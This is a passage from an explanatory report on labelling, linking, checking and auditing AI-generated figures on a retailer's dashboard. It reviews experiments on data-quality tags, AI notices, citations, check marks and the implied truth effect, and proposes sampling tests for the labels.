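These controls could take longer than the work the model replaced. Suppose the retailer has 40 gaps a quarter, mostly in single shops, and the model saves an analyst 20 minutes on each, or about 13 hours in total. If every estimate needed 90 minutes of evidence, review and sign-off, the controls would take 60 hours, and the retailer would do better to phone the shops for the missing figures.

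Effort should therefore depend on *materiality*, which is whether an error could change a reasonable reader's decisions. The PCAOB tells auditors to focus most on the areas of highest risk, and doesn't require them to test a control if its failure would create no reasonable possibility of a material misstatement.

If only three of the 40 gaps could affect a headline, the full control takes 4.5 hours. The other 37 estimates get an automatic label and record, plus perhaps two hours of checking that they don't add up to a large amount. The total is 6.5 hours, about half the time the model saves. This excludes the cost of setting up the system, which a company with only a few gaps a year might never recover.

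Materiality also depends on who uses the figure. An error of 0.01m won't noticeably change the company's growth rate, but it could determine whether a small shop closes. A manager making that decision needs a stricter threshold than the board does.

Sometimes the easiest control is not to use the model. Emett advises companies to ask first whether generative AI is the right tool, because simpler automation can be more reliable. If engineers expect to repair West's feed within two days, the retailer can show 10.00m, labelled as excluding West, until the repair is done.

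## Whether data-quality tags change decisions

A manager who sees "estimate" next to West's 2.00m can still use the number as if it came from the ledger. Researchers call a mark that shows how reliable data are a *data-quality tag*, and they have been testing since the 1990s whether such tags change decisions. In a typical experiment, everyone gets the same data and faces the same decision, but only some people see tags. If they choose differently from the people who don't, the tags had an effect.

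The tags in these experiments rated data quality and did not mention AI (the next section covers notices that content is AI-made). They often slowed people down. Whether they changed people's choices depended on the task, the reader's experience and the tag's design.

### The early experiments

Chengalur-Smith, Ballou and Pazer (1999), in *The impact of data quality information on decision making*, tested the same data without tags, with a two-category rating, and with a numerical score. When the options clearly differed, tags changed which one people preferred, and people still agreed with each other. The result is encouraging, but participants worked on paper with fewer than ten options.

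Shanks (2001), in *The Impact of Data Quality Tagging on Decision Outcomes*, used a database of 100 apartments. Undergraduates picked one by comparing rent, commuting time, parking and number of rooms. The tags scored each column's accuracy from 0 to 100, and commuting time scored far worse than the rest. The software ranked the apartments in one of two ways:

- The **additive** strategy gives an apartment points for every column and adds them up.
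- **Elimination by attributes** sorts by the most important column and uses the next one only to separate apartments that tie.

Tags changed which apartment participants preferred when they used elimination by attributes, but not when they used the additive strategy. Many participants dropped commuting time because of its low data-quality score. Under elimination by attributes, dropping the column that someone sorts by first reorders the whole list. The additive strategy sums several columns, so the same apartment often stays on top when one is dropped. A dashboard that combines ten measures into one "regional health score" works like the additive strategy, so a tag on one of the ten may well not change the decision.

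Under the additive strategy, the tags also raised the average decision time from 6.1 to 9.1 minutes.

Shanks reports that tags did not reduce agreement within the groups, but this is doubtful. A *p-value* is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the tags had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. The paper gives p-values of 0.077 and 0.609 for agreement. Both are identical to the p-values for participants' confidence, and neither fits the test statistic next to it. For elimination by attributes, the statistic of 4.286 would give a p-value of about 0.04 in a simple comparison of two groups, so the change in agreement would be significant. Someone seems to have copied the p-values for confidence into the table for agreement.

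### Which readers use tags

In *The Impact of Experience and Time on the Use of Data Quality* (2003), Fisher, Chengalur-Smith and Ballou found that people use tags more as they progress from novice to professional, and recommended tags for managers with no experience in the particular field. At the retailer, West's regional manager may know from memory whether 2.00m is plausible, but a new finance director has to rely on the label.

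Tags can also make people disagree. In the early experiments, experts agreed with each other less when they had tags, according to *Ensuring Positive Impact of Data Quality Metadata* (Shankaranarayanan and Zhu, 2014). The researchers suspected that each expert used the tags differently, so they tested giving everyone a rule for using them.

Their 135 students ranked digital cameras, using weights that showed how much each feature mattered to buyers. One group also saw how accurate each weight was and got a method for including that accuracy in the calculation. This group's top choices differed significantly from the other group's, whatever the participants' experience. On the harder task, with seven cameras and eight features, agreement fell among the less experienced:

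| Participants | Picked their group's favourite, no tags | Picked their group's favourite, tags and rule |
|---|---|---|
| Less than two years' work experience | 76% | 52% |
| Had owned or used at most one camera | 84% | 59% |

Agreement did not change significantly among more experienced participants or on an easier task with four cameras. Participants were told to recalculate, so the change in top choices mainly shows that they followed instructions. Nobody got tags without the recalculation rule, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. If a company already has a rule for adjusting a figure, it can have software apply the rule and spare readers the arithmetic.

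Knowledge of data quality seems to help too. In Moges, Van Vlasselaer and colleagues' *Determining the use of data quality metadata (DQM) for decision making purposes* (2016), people with some awareness of data quality used tags more than people with none and made more accurate decisions. But using tags made decisions less efficient. Moges and colleagues suggest training, though people who already know about data quality may differ in other ways, so a short course might not have the same effect. Moges and colleagues also advise organisations to test tags in their own setting before maintaining them in a data warehouse.

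Regular spreadsheet users may be the hardest to convince that data-quality tags are useful. Haruki, Kato and colleagues (2025), in *Development of Automated Data Quality Assessment and Evaluation Indices by Analytical Experience*, asked 41 people to judge the quality of 12 datasets, some from the raw data alone and others with added charts and tables about their quality. The extra information significantly reduced mistakes about which datasets were more accurate. Everyone did the raw-data part first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. People who analysed data with programming languages found the information most useful, and regular Excel users found it least useful. In a small eye-tracking test, the Excel users kept looking back at the raw data. Many dashboard readers are Excel users, so a label should link to the rows behind the figure.

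### Price and Shanks' 62 participants

For *The Impact of Data Quality Tags on Decision-Making Outcomes and Process* (2011), Price and Shanks first interviewed nine people who made decisions from data at work, then ran their own experiment. The interviewees preferred the word "accuracy", a traffic-light symbol, and an explanation of what the tag meant and how it was worked out. One interviewee would not trust a tag without that explanation.

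Price and Shanks built tags to this design and tested them on 62 postgraduate students, who again chose from 100 apartments. Commuting time had a red light, and the other columns had yellow or green ones. Price and Shanks expected the conditions to favour tags, because earlier studies had found that people used them more in simple tasks and when they had experience.

| | Additive, no tags | Additive, tags | Elimination, no tags | Elimination, tags |
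|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 15 | 16 | 14 | 17 |
| Chose the most popular apartment | 12 (80%) | 8 (50%) | 7 (50%) | 6 (35%) |
| Average decision time | 4.14 | 6.38 | 5.29 | 6.47 |

Under each strategy, the most popular apartment was the same with and without tags. Fewer people chose it when they saw tags, but neither difference was significant (p = .171 for the additive strategy and .645 for elimination). Confidence did not change significantly either.

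The only significant result was the longer decision time under the additive strategy (p = .046). The paper gives no unit for the times, but they are presumably in minutes. With about eight tests in the experiment, one result like this could easily occur by chance. But Shanks had found a similar increase under the same strategy (about 50% in both experiments), so the effect is probably real.

The groups were so small that "no significant change" is only weak evidence that tags don't affect choice. Suppose tags cut the share choosing the favourite from 80% to 50%. An experiment with 15 or 16 people per group would detect that drop only about one time in four. Detecting it four times in five would take roughly 45 people per group. For the additive strategy, the data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to a drop of about 60 percentage points.

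Participants' comments afterwards are more informative. Of the 33 who saw tags, only two ignored commuting time because of its poor quality, and another two because they didn't care about commuting. The other 29 used it, and 28 of them understood the tag.

They used the commuting-time figure because commuting time mattered too much to leave out, given petrol prices, traffic and the environment. Several planned to visit the apartment and could check the journey then. Some assumed the figure was "probably not too far off", and one used it because "it was all that was available".

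These reasons are sensible, and a manager looking at West's revenue could give all of them. The growth rate can't be calculated without West, and 2.00m may be the only number on the page. Under the additive strategy, the software also made participants either include commuting time or leave it out, so they couldn't reduce its weight. Under elimination by attributes, they could rely on it less by ranking it below other columns.

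Price and Shanks then asked 13 similar people to think aloud while choosing. Those with tags spent 29% of their time working out the problem and deciding which columns to use, compared with 16% for those without. Six of the seven who saw tags still used commuting time. Two participants repeatedly said they shouldn't use it but did anyway. So the tags took up people's attention and time but rarely changed what they did.

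One plausible explanation, from an interviewee in the earlier study, is that tags matter most for *moderately* important data, because people use critical data and ignore unimportant data regardless of quality. If that is right, a tag alone will have the least effect on how people use headline figures, which is where a company most needs it to work.

Price and Shanks concluded that their evidence does not justify the cost of tags. That conclusion is fair for a symbol on a whole column in a low-stakes task. They thought people might behave differently in a hospital emergency room, where a mistake shows quickly and does serious harm. The experiment also couldn't show whether tags lead to better choices, because no apartment was objectively the right choice once people knew that commuting times were unreliable.

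### When readers have something else to use

Tags seem to work better when people can switch to other data. In *DataPilot*, Narechania, Du and colleagues (2023) gave 36 people a table of online shopping data with 1,000 rows and 42 columns and asked them to build a dashboard about what drives sales. A third worked without tags. Another third saw a coloured quality mark on each column and could filter or sort by quality. The rest also saw how often earlier participants had used each column.

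People who saw the quality marks chose fewer columns, and more of those columns were high quality. They also reported more confidence and slightly more mental demand. Some of the people who worked without marks later admitted they had assumed nothing was missing or had forgotten to check.

With 42 columns, people could often find a substitute. In an example from the paper, an engineer replaces a mostly empty column for customers' operating systems with a browser column that contains similar information. Price and Shanks' students had no second column for commuting time. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so the comparison only suggests that substitutes matter. Narechania and colleagues also measured success partly by their own quality scores and did not ask experts whether the finished dashboards were better.

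### Asterisks, red text and ranges

The group behind Mimir, the software that highlights cells whose values depend on guesses, also tested how a mark's appearance affects readers. In *Communicating Data Quality in On-Demand Curation*, Kumari, Achmiz and Kennedy (2016) asked 14 people, mostly computer science students, to rank three products. Each product had ratings from three sources, chosen so that the average and the best two ratings gave the same ranking. The researchers then marked two to four of the nine ratings as uncertain.

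Someone who ignored the marks would usually produce the ranking implied by the raw numbers, but discarding the marked ratings would often change that ranking. A random ranking would match 17% of the time.

| Mark on uncertain ratings | Agreement with the raw numbers |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Asterisk | 73% |
| Red text | 45% |
| Red cell background | 56% |
| Range, such as 4.5 ± 0.5 | 89% |

Participants treated the asterisk as a minor caveat and the red marks as signs of serious error, although all three came with the same explanation that the values were uncertain. About half reacted badly to the red cells, and some said the cells scared them. Most ignored the ratings in red cells except to break ties.

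The ranges were mostly too narrow to change the ranking, so the 89% for ranges does not mean that people ignored them. Some people checked whether the uncertainty could affect the result, and others used the lowest value as a worst case. Both methods usually gave the original ranking, which was a reasonable answer. Several participants also found the ranges reassuring.

With only 14 people, the difference between red text and red cells may be chance. Everyone also saw the marks in the same order, from asterisk to red cells, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. Kumari and colleagues suspected that the order was why people asked for more information most often when they saw asterisks. Unlike in the apartment experiments, the marks made no significant difference to decision time. The large gap between an asterisk and red is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

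A strong mark can do harm if it makes readers throw away a usable estimate. If West's 2.00m appears in a red cell and a manager leaves it out, the remaining 10.00m looks like a 9.1% fall in revenue. If West's true revenue was above 1.00m, leaving it out would be a larger error than using the estimate.

### How investors price Level 3 values

Investors' use of fair values offers evidence from outside the laboratory. These values are labelled from Level 1 (market prices) to Level 3 (a company's own inputs). The American standard that introduced the levels, then called FAS 157, took effect just as the 2008 financial crisis began. Researchers can estimate from share prices how much investors think each reported dollar is worth. An estimate of 0.80, for example, means that investors value each reported dollar at 80 cents.

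*FAS 157 and the Impact of Corporate Governance Mechanisms* (Song, Thomas and Yi, 2010) did this for banks in the first three quarters of 2008, and compared those with weak and strong *governance* (the arrangements for supervising a company's managers). *Market pricing of banks' fair value assets reported under SFAS 157* (Goh, Li and colleagues, 2015) followed banks until 2011.

| Banks | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
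|---|---|---|---|
| Weak governance, early 2008 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| Strong governance, early 2008 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| All in the later study, 2008 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| All in the later study, 2011 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

In early 2008, investors gave almost no value to Level 3 assets at weakly governed banks, but accepted most of the reported value at strongly governed ones. Goh and colleagues estimated that from 2008 to 2011 investors valued a dollar of Level 3 assets at 87 cents, compared with $1.02 for Level 1 and 96 cents for Level 2. By 2011 the difference between Level 3 and the other levels was no longer significant.

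The discount probably reflects ordinary estimation error more than fear of cheating. If investors suspected managers of inflating Level 3 values, they should have put less trust in banks with large Level 3 gains, but Goh and colleagues found no such effect. Estimation error is also the main worry with West.

Outside checks seem to help. *Voluntary fair value disclosures beyond SFAS 157's three-level estimates* reports that investors put a higher price on Level 3 assets at companies that went beyond the standard and described how they made sure their fair values were reliable. The two most important disclosures were that prices came from independent outsiders and that the company had put its assets in the right levels. This is the nearest evidence on auditing, but it concerns pricing services, not audit quality.

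Results from other places vary. In *Value relevance of fair values in different investor protection environments*, Siekkinen (2015) studied financial firms in 34 countries and found that only Level 1 values matter to investors where the law protects them poorly. But Bhuiyan and Habib's *Value relevance of reported changes in fair values* suggests that Level 3 inputs did not make fair values less useful to investors in Australian property companies.

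None of this proves that the label itself caused the discount. Level 3 assets are harder to sell, and investors might have marked them down in a crisis whatever the accounts called them. Other worries also affect prices. Goh and colleagues found that investors paid less even for Level 1 and 2 assets at banks with little capital, perhaps because those banks might have to sell in a hurry.

Still, investors appear to give less weight to less reliable figures, while most of the apartment hunters used such figures anyway. Investors have money at stake and can adjust a price by a few cents, whereas half of the apartment hunters could only include a column or leave it out.

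### Designing West's label

The retailer should match the mark to what it wants readers to do. Red suits a figure that nobody should use, such as one that failed a check against the ledger. An asterisk is easy to overlook, so it suits an estimate too small to affect any conclusion. For West, the best mark is a range, written as "2.00m, estimate (1.40m to 2.30m)". Readers can then check whether the uncertainty matters for their decision, as some participants in Kumari and colleagues' study did.

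A "low confidence" tag with no explanation of how it was derived gives readers no reason to believe it and no way to judge how far to trust the number. The retailer could write: "Estimated from twelve earlier quarters. In past tests, actual revenue was 70% to 115% of the estimate." It should also add any outside evidence, such as the bank deposits and card receipts that point to about 1.95m. The full method can go behind a link, because the apartment experiments suggest that extra information slows readers down. A visual display may reduce that burden. *Enhancing decision-making with data quality metadata* (Shankaranarayanan and Zhu, 2021) reports a test with 51 people in which such a display lowered perceived mental demand and improved decisions, though it acknowledges that the sample was small.

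People who have only one number will probably use it, however it is labelled. The retailer can therefore add a growth rate that excludes West, comparing the other three regions with the same regions a year earlier. If West took 1.80m of last year's 11.00m, the others took 9.20m, and their 10.00m this year is growth of 8.7%. The manager can use that figure to judge those three regions, and the range of 3.6% to 11.8% to judge the whole company. Neither can be used for decisions about West itself, so the label should also give the date when the retailer expects the ledger data.

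## What AI notices and source links change in readers' judgement

The range on West's label shows how far off the estimate might be. A dashboard can also give readers three other cues about a figure:

- a **notice** that AI produced it, such as "AI-generated"
- a **link** that opens its source or calculation
- a **check mark**, which appears when the figure has passed a check

A notice only describes where a figure came from. Readers can follow a source link and judge the evidence themselves, whereas a check mark shows someone else's verdict. Experiments on these cues usually measure changes in trust, but it matters more whether readers get better at telling right figures from wrong ones.

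### Caution and accuracy

Suppose a manager accepts 90% of right figures and 60% of wrong ones. After the retailer adds a notice, the manager accepts 80% of right figures and 43% of wrong ones. The manager now lets fewer errors through, but also rejects twice as many right figures. Psychologists separate the ability to tell the two apart from general caution by calculating *sensitivity*:

sensitivity = z(share of right figures accepted) − z(share of wrong figures accepted)

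The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The manager's sensitivity was 1.03 before the notice and 1.02 after it. The notice made the manager more cautious but no better at spotting errors. If the manager had instead accepted 95% of right figures and 30% of wrong ones after the notice, sensitivity would have risen to 2.17.

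In other studies, people rate the accuracy of statements, and researchers compare the average ratings of the true and false ones. They often report *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

### Notices that AI was involved

AI notices usually lower trust. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use lowered trust, even among people who already suspected it. The effect may shrink as people get used to AI. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), people judged labelled texts to be less accurate, but the drop was smaller among those the researchers had first reminded about generative AI.

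Readers may also take the notice to mean more than it does. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites research by Altay and Gilardi that linked distrust of AI-labelled headlines to the assumption that AI had done all the work. A manager who sees "AI" beside North's 4.20m might think a chatbot made up the number, when a model only wrote the query.

Labelling figures as AI-generated may reduce trust more on dashboards that also show human-produced figures. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles.

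The best test of whether notices improve judgement used social media posts. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people whether the claims in 24 posts were true. Half the claims were true, and AI had made half the images for each kind of claim. Participants who saw "AI-Generated" labels on images tended to treat them as a sign that the claim was false:

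- They were slightly better at rejecting false claims with AI images (84.9% with a label, 82.1% without).
- They rejected more of the true claims with AI images.
- They believed more of the false claims with human-made images.

The labels didn't make people better judges. Sensitivity fell from 0.47 to 0.41, though the drop is tiny and barely significant (p = .046), and the lower figure includes people who saw some labels on the wrong images.

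The same problem would arise with figures. A notice beside West's figure of 2.00m would lower readers' trust by the same amount whether the ledger later showed 1.98m or 1.50m.

### Links that few people open

A link can raise trust even if nobody uses it. In Ding, Facciani and colleagues' *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), 303 people asked a chatbot questions and rated their trust in its answers. Each person's answers came with no links, one link or five. Some people got relevant links, and others got links taken from unrelated questions.

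People trusted answers more when they included links, but five links raised trust no more than one did. Ding and colleagues report that even random links raised trust compared with no links, though less than relevant links did. The gain from random links disappeared when people checked them. Those answers scored 7.55 out of 10 for trust, compared with 7.73 for answers with no links, which is not a significant difference.

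Participants checked the links for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and checking meant hovering over a link to see the web address, not reading the page. They had less trust in the answers they checked, perhaps because they were more likely to check answers they already doubted.

### Showing the steps behind a figure

Links are more useful when they show readers how a figure was calculated. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes links designed for questions about web traffic. In its example, a chatbot reports that 31.3% of users leave an online shop between adding an item to the cart and starting to pay. A manager who can't read code can't tell whether that means 31.3% of all visitors or of those who added an item.

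Their system makes the calculation visible in four steps:

1. The AI agent requests calculations from a set of fixed functions. One function selects a group, such as mobile visits from South Africa, and another counts how many of those visits reached each stage.
2. The software saves each result in a *reference table*, together with the steps that produced it. Every value has an identifier.
3. The agent puts each figure in its answer inside a tag with the identifiers behind it. The tag for 31.3% subtracts the 36.0% of visits that reached the checkout from the 67.3% that added an item.
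4. When the reader hovers over the figure, a panel shows the steps in words and small charts.

The panel shows that 31.3% is a share of all mobile visits from South Africa. As a share of visits that added an item, it would be 46.5%. These tags, like Solatorio's, tie a figure to a stored value, but the panel also helps the reader check what the figure measures.

Law and colleagues tested the idea in two experiments, each with 90 crowd workers whose jobs involved data analysis. In each experiment, 30 workers saw no explanation, 30 saw code with its output, and 30 saw the citation panel. All rated ten statements from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate).

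In the first experiment, the average rating was 0.93 without an explanation, 2.44 with code and 2.55 with citations. Compared with no explanation, the effect size (d), calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, was 1.67 for code and 1.80 for citations. Because every statement was correct, the experiment couldn't show whether people had become better judges or just more trusting.

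Four of the ten statements in the second experiment were deliberately wrong. One rounded 1,844 up to "over 2,000", and another gave a percentage for all ages as if it described people aged 45 to 70.

| Explanation | Correct statements | Wrong statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.63 | −0.52 |
| Code | 2.40 | 0.03 | 2.37 |
| Citations | 2.79 | −2.17 | 4.96 |

Without an explanation, people rated the wrong statements higher than the correct ones. Compared with no explanation, citations raised ratings of correct statements (d = 2.39) and lowered ratings of wrong ones (d = −3.45). Compared with code, citations significantly changed ratings only for wrong statements, which they lowered (d = −1.80).

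These effects are very large, but they don't measure citations alone. The software also highlighted wrong statements in red, along with the part of the calculation that contradicted them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the link from that of the failed check. The participants who saw code got no red marks, so their difference of 2.37 is a better guide to the effect of seeing the calculation alone.

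The explanation was also already open on the screen. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people had to hover, and did so for about one answer in ten. If managers hovered as rarely, most of the benefit would be lost.

### What the link should open

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people 15 answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. To check the answers, a third of the participants got the full article, a third got the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third got an explanation written by a language model.

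| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (approximate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The last row follows from the two above it if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but the errors people made were very different. Those who read the model's explanation accepted nearly every right answer and most of the wrong ones. The explanations made people much more likely to accept an answer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Sensitivity, calculated from the same averages, was 2.0 with the full article, 1.9 with passages and 1.8 with explanations.

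The explanations were biased towards supporting the answers. Irons and colleagues asked a fairly small model to justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would check it. A stronger model that gave reasons for and against each answer might do better. Still, many "explain this number" buttons on dashboards probably work similarly, because the model starts from the number and generates reasons for it.

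Passages also have limits. When an answer combined information from several parts of an article, people with the full article did best, although their lead over those with passages wasn't significant. Similarly, no single row is enough to confirm a total like the retailer's 12.00m.

### Check marks

Check marks can affect readers' judgement more than notices do, at least when the marks are correct. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to rate three short texts on silk, matcha and quantum computing from 0 (fabricated) to 10 (factual). Some texts were true, and others contained inventions such as a "Hua Dynasty". Each person saw one text without a cue, one with a "Made with AI" banner, and one with a panel that listed sources and showed how many claims had passed a check, such as "5 / 5". The researchers call this measure *provenance density*.

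| Cue | True texts | Fabricated texts | Difference | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.78 | 6.28 | −0.50 | −0.21 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 6.70 | 5.04 | 1.66 | 0.68 |
| Provenance density | 8.08 | 3.93 | 4.15 | 1.82 |

The banner's result is puzzling because the banner looked the same on true and fabricated texts, so it couldn't show readers which was which. True texts even got higher ratings with the banner than without it, though such notices usually lower ratings. The choice of texts may explain the result, since the fabricated text with a banner was always about quantum computing, while the true ones were about silk or matcha. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design didn't combine every topic with every cue, so the d of 0.68 is weak evidence that a banner helps.

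The panel's result is an upper limit, because the researchers set the panel by hand and it was always right. They also tested an automatic version on 200 AI-generated answers, 41 of which a judging model had marked as false. The automatic score would rank a random correct answer above a random false one only 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One weakness was that many web pages support popular misconceptions.

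In both experiments, people followed the verdict on the screen, which was always right. If readers also follow a mark that is right half the time, the mark will do harm. Comparing a figure with the ledger should be far more reliable than a web search, but the retailer has to measure how reliable it is before displaying the mark.

### Why unmarked figures look checked

Marking some figures also changes how readers judge the rest. In the *implied truth effect*, readers take the lack of a warning as a sign that someone has checked an item and found it correct.

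In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 people 24 news headlines, half of them false. Some participants saw a "disputed" warning on six of the twelve false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the average accuracy rating of the marked headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. Ratings rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false headlines without a warning, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. The average rise per unmarked headline was about a third of the fall per marked one.

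These changes are small, so the researchers tried a more obvious mark. They stamped "FALSE" across headlines and asked 1,568 people which ones they would consider sharing. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamps on most of the true headlines.

| | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would share false headlines with a stamp | | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| Would share false headlines without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
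| Would share true headlines without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| Would share true headlines with a stamp | | | 46.0% |
| Thought unstamped headlines had passed a check | | 38.3% | 16.0% |

The "FALSE" group was told that a headline without a stamp might not have been checked, but more than a third still thought that these headlines had passed a check. A note in the dashboard's legend therefore probably won't prevent the misunderstanding. Adding "TRUE" stamps removed the effect but also made people slightly warier of unstamped headlines, including true ones.

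Readers are partly right to trust unmarked figures more. If 10% of figures are wrong, and reviewers examine a quarter of all figures and mark every error they find, the error rate among the unmarked figures falls to 7.7%. Readers are wrong if they assume that reviewers examined everything and that the rate is zero.

Later evidence of this side effect is mixed. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022) describes a study in which fact-check labels didn't affect the perceived accuracy of unlabelled headlines. But in an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, AI labels made people more likely to believe false claims paired with human-made images.

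### Thirty warnings among 200 figures

Suppose a dashboard has 200 figures and 30 of them carry a warning. If each warning lowers trust in its figure by three units, the headline experiments suggest that trust in each unmarked figure rises by about one unit:

- 30 marked figures × 3 = 90 units of trust lost
- 170 unmarked figures × 1 = 170 units of trust gained

The warnings would make the dashboard as a whole look more trustworthy. The two amounts would balance at 50 warnings, or at about 64 based on the sharing results for false headlines.

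This extra trust is justified if a program compared all 200 figures with the ledger and only the 30 marked ones failed. But if the program checked only 60 figures and 30 of them failed, 140 of the 170 unmarked figures are unchecked. If 10% of those are wrong, readers will trust 14 wrong figures more than they did before the retailer added warnings.

If 20 managers read the dashboard and misunderstand it as often as the participants did, about eight will think those 140 figures have passed a check. Marking the 30 figures that did pass would cut that to about three managers.

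This is only a rough guide, since it applies results for political headlines to business figures. The effect may also be weaker here because 15% of the figures on this dashboard are marked, compared with at least a quarter of the headlines in the experiments. Pennycook and colleagues expect a smaller effect when readers believe that most items are unchecked.

### Doubting a figure and using it anyway

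Most of these experiments measured what people believed, not what they did. The two can differ, as with the apartment hunters who relied on commuting times marked as poor quality.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of gap among 26 NASA scientists and engineers. They edited two drafts that a language model had written about research papers on Mars missions, and could question a chatbot about the papers. For one draft, the chatbot's answers had ordinary source links. For the other, the PaperTrail interface split each answer into claims, matched them with evidence from the papers, and showed which claims had no support and what the answer had left out.

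Participants' trust in the model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail (d = 0.44), but they kept about as much of the model's text. On a scale where 1 means an unchanged draft, their drafts averaged 0.73 with ordinary links and 0.75 with PaperTrail, and the difference was not significant. They also found PaperTrail harder to use.

The scale counts only changed words, so a participant who leaves a good sentence alone gets the same score as one who misses a mistake. With 26 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. The participants' comments are more informative. More than half mentioned a lack of time, because the researchers had suggested about 20 minutes per draft and the system was slow. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

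Managers with a deadline are in a similar position. In the other experiments, crowd workers had to judge items one at a time, and nothing depended on their answers. A manager usually opens a dashboard to make a decision rather than to check its figures. People given three passages needed 33 seconds per answer. At that rate, checking 200 figures would take 110 minutes, but checking the ten most important would take five and a half.

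Managers know their business better than crowd workers would. But none of these experiments tested managers using their own company's dashboard, so nobody knows how much that knowledge makes up for the lack of time.

### What to leave unmarked, what to link and what to withhold

**An unmarked figure should mean "matched to ledger".** Readers tend to assume that unmarked figures have passed a check, so the safest design makes that assumption true. East's 2.70m therefore needs an "unchecked" mark, even though no AI produced it. If this puts marks on most of the page, the retailer should run the automatic checks on more figures. Until then, it should mark figures that passed as well as those that failed, and explain that a blank means "not checked".

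**One click should open the calculation and the rows behind it.** For the growth rate, the panel could show:

- total this year: 12.00m, including an estimate of 2.00m for West
- total last year: 11.00m
- growth: (12.00 − 11.00) / 11.00 = 9.1%

The panel should also give the period and the shops included, since models often get those wrong. Analysts can have a further link to the code and the full table. A model's explanation of why the figure is right shouldn't replace this evidence. For the few headline figures, the panel should be open by default, because most people won't click.

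**The retailer should withhold a figure when using it would do more harm than good on average.** Suppose a figure has a probability p of being wrong. A manager who uses it gains G if it is right and loses L if it is wrong, so the average result is:

(1 − p) × G − p × L

If a wrong figure does four times as much harm as a right one does good, using AI-generated figures does net harm once more than 20% of them are wrong. A warning that makes managers use these figures half as often halves the net harm, but only a cue that helps them tell right figures from wrong ones can turn it into a net benefit.

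A figure with no source should be left out of the report or dashboard, and one that failed its check should be withheld until someone has reviewed it.

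## Testing whether the labels can be trusted

A company that uses labels to decide which figures to withhold or mark needs to know whether the labels are right. The retailer can count how many figures have a label, trace a sample to the source, plant invented figures to see whether the scheme catches them, and find out whether readers act on the marks. A program can do most of the counting every month. The other tests take people's time, so once a quarter is more realistic, with an extra round of planted figures whenever the company changes a model.

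### Counting the labels

*Coverage* is the share of displayed figures that have an origin label. The count has to start from the pages readers see, because a count from the database of labels would miss unlabelled figures and always give 100%. Similarly, according to the PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones.

Suppose the retailer shows 10,000 figures in a month. The 8,000 on dashboards all have labels, but only 1,600 of the 2,000 in slides and commentary do. Coverage is 96% overall but 80% in slides and commentary, which may be all the directors read. If 300 of the 9,600 labels are "unknown", only 93% of the figures have a label that shows how they were produced. The retailer should track this percentage as well as overall coverage, since a program could reach full coverage by labelling everything "unknown".

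### Tracing 300 figures

Next, someone randomly picks 300 figures labelled "recorded" and checks each one's value, region, period and unit against its source system. They also check which account posted the entry, in case an AI agent wrote it.

If 1% of these figures had a fault, the chance of tracing 300 without finding one would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. So tracing 300 figures without finding a fault gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. A shortcut called the *rule of three* gives the same answer by setting the upper limit on the error rate at 3/*n* when *n* figures have no faults. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use this rule for side effects that nobody observed in a trial.

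| Figures traced without a fault | Upper limit on the error rate | Work at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 5 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 250 hours |

The PCAOB uses the first row as an example for auditors. A limit of 1% still allows up to 40 faults among 4,000 figures. A single fault in the sample of 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

A figure that nobody can trace should count as a fault, as it ordinarily does in an audit. Otherwise the test would leave out the worst records. The sample should also cover the whole quarter, with each figure picked individually. Taking ten figures from each of 30 dashboards would be less informative, because figures from the same table often share a fault.

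The people who trace the figures will miss some faults too. If they noticed only 60%, the average in the spreadsheet inspections, finding no faults in a sample of 300 would put the upper limit on the fault rate at about 1.7%. The retailer should trace every headline figure, because these are too important to check only by sampling. It also needs a separate sample of figures labelled "computed by fixed code", the label on most dashboard totals.

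### Planting 40 invented figures

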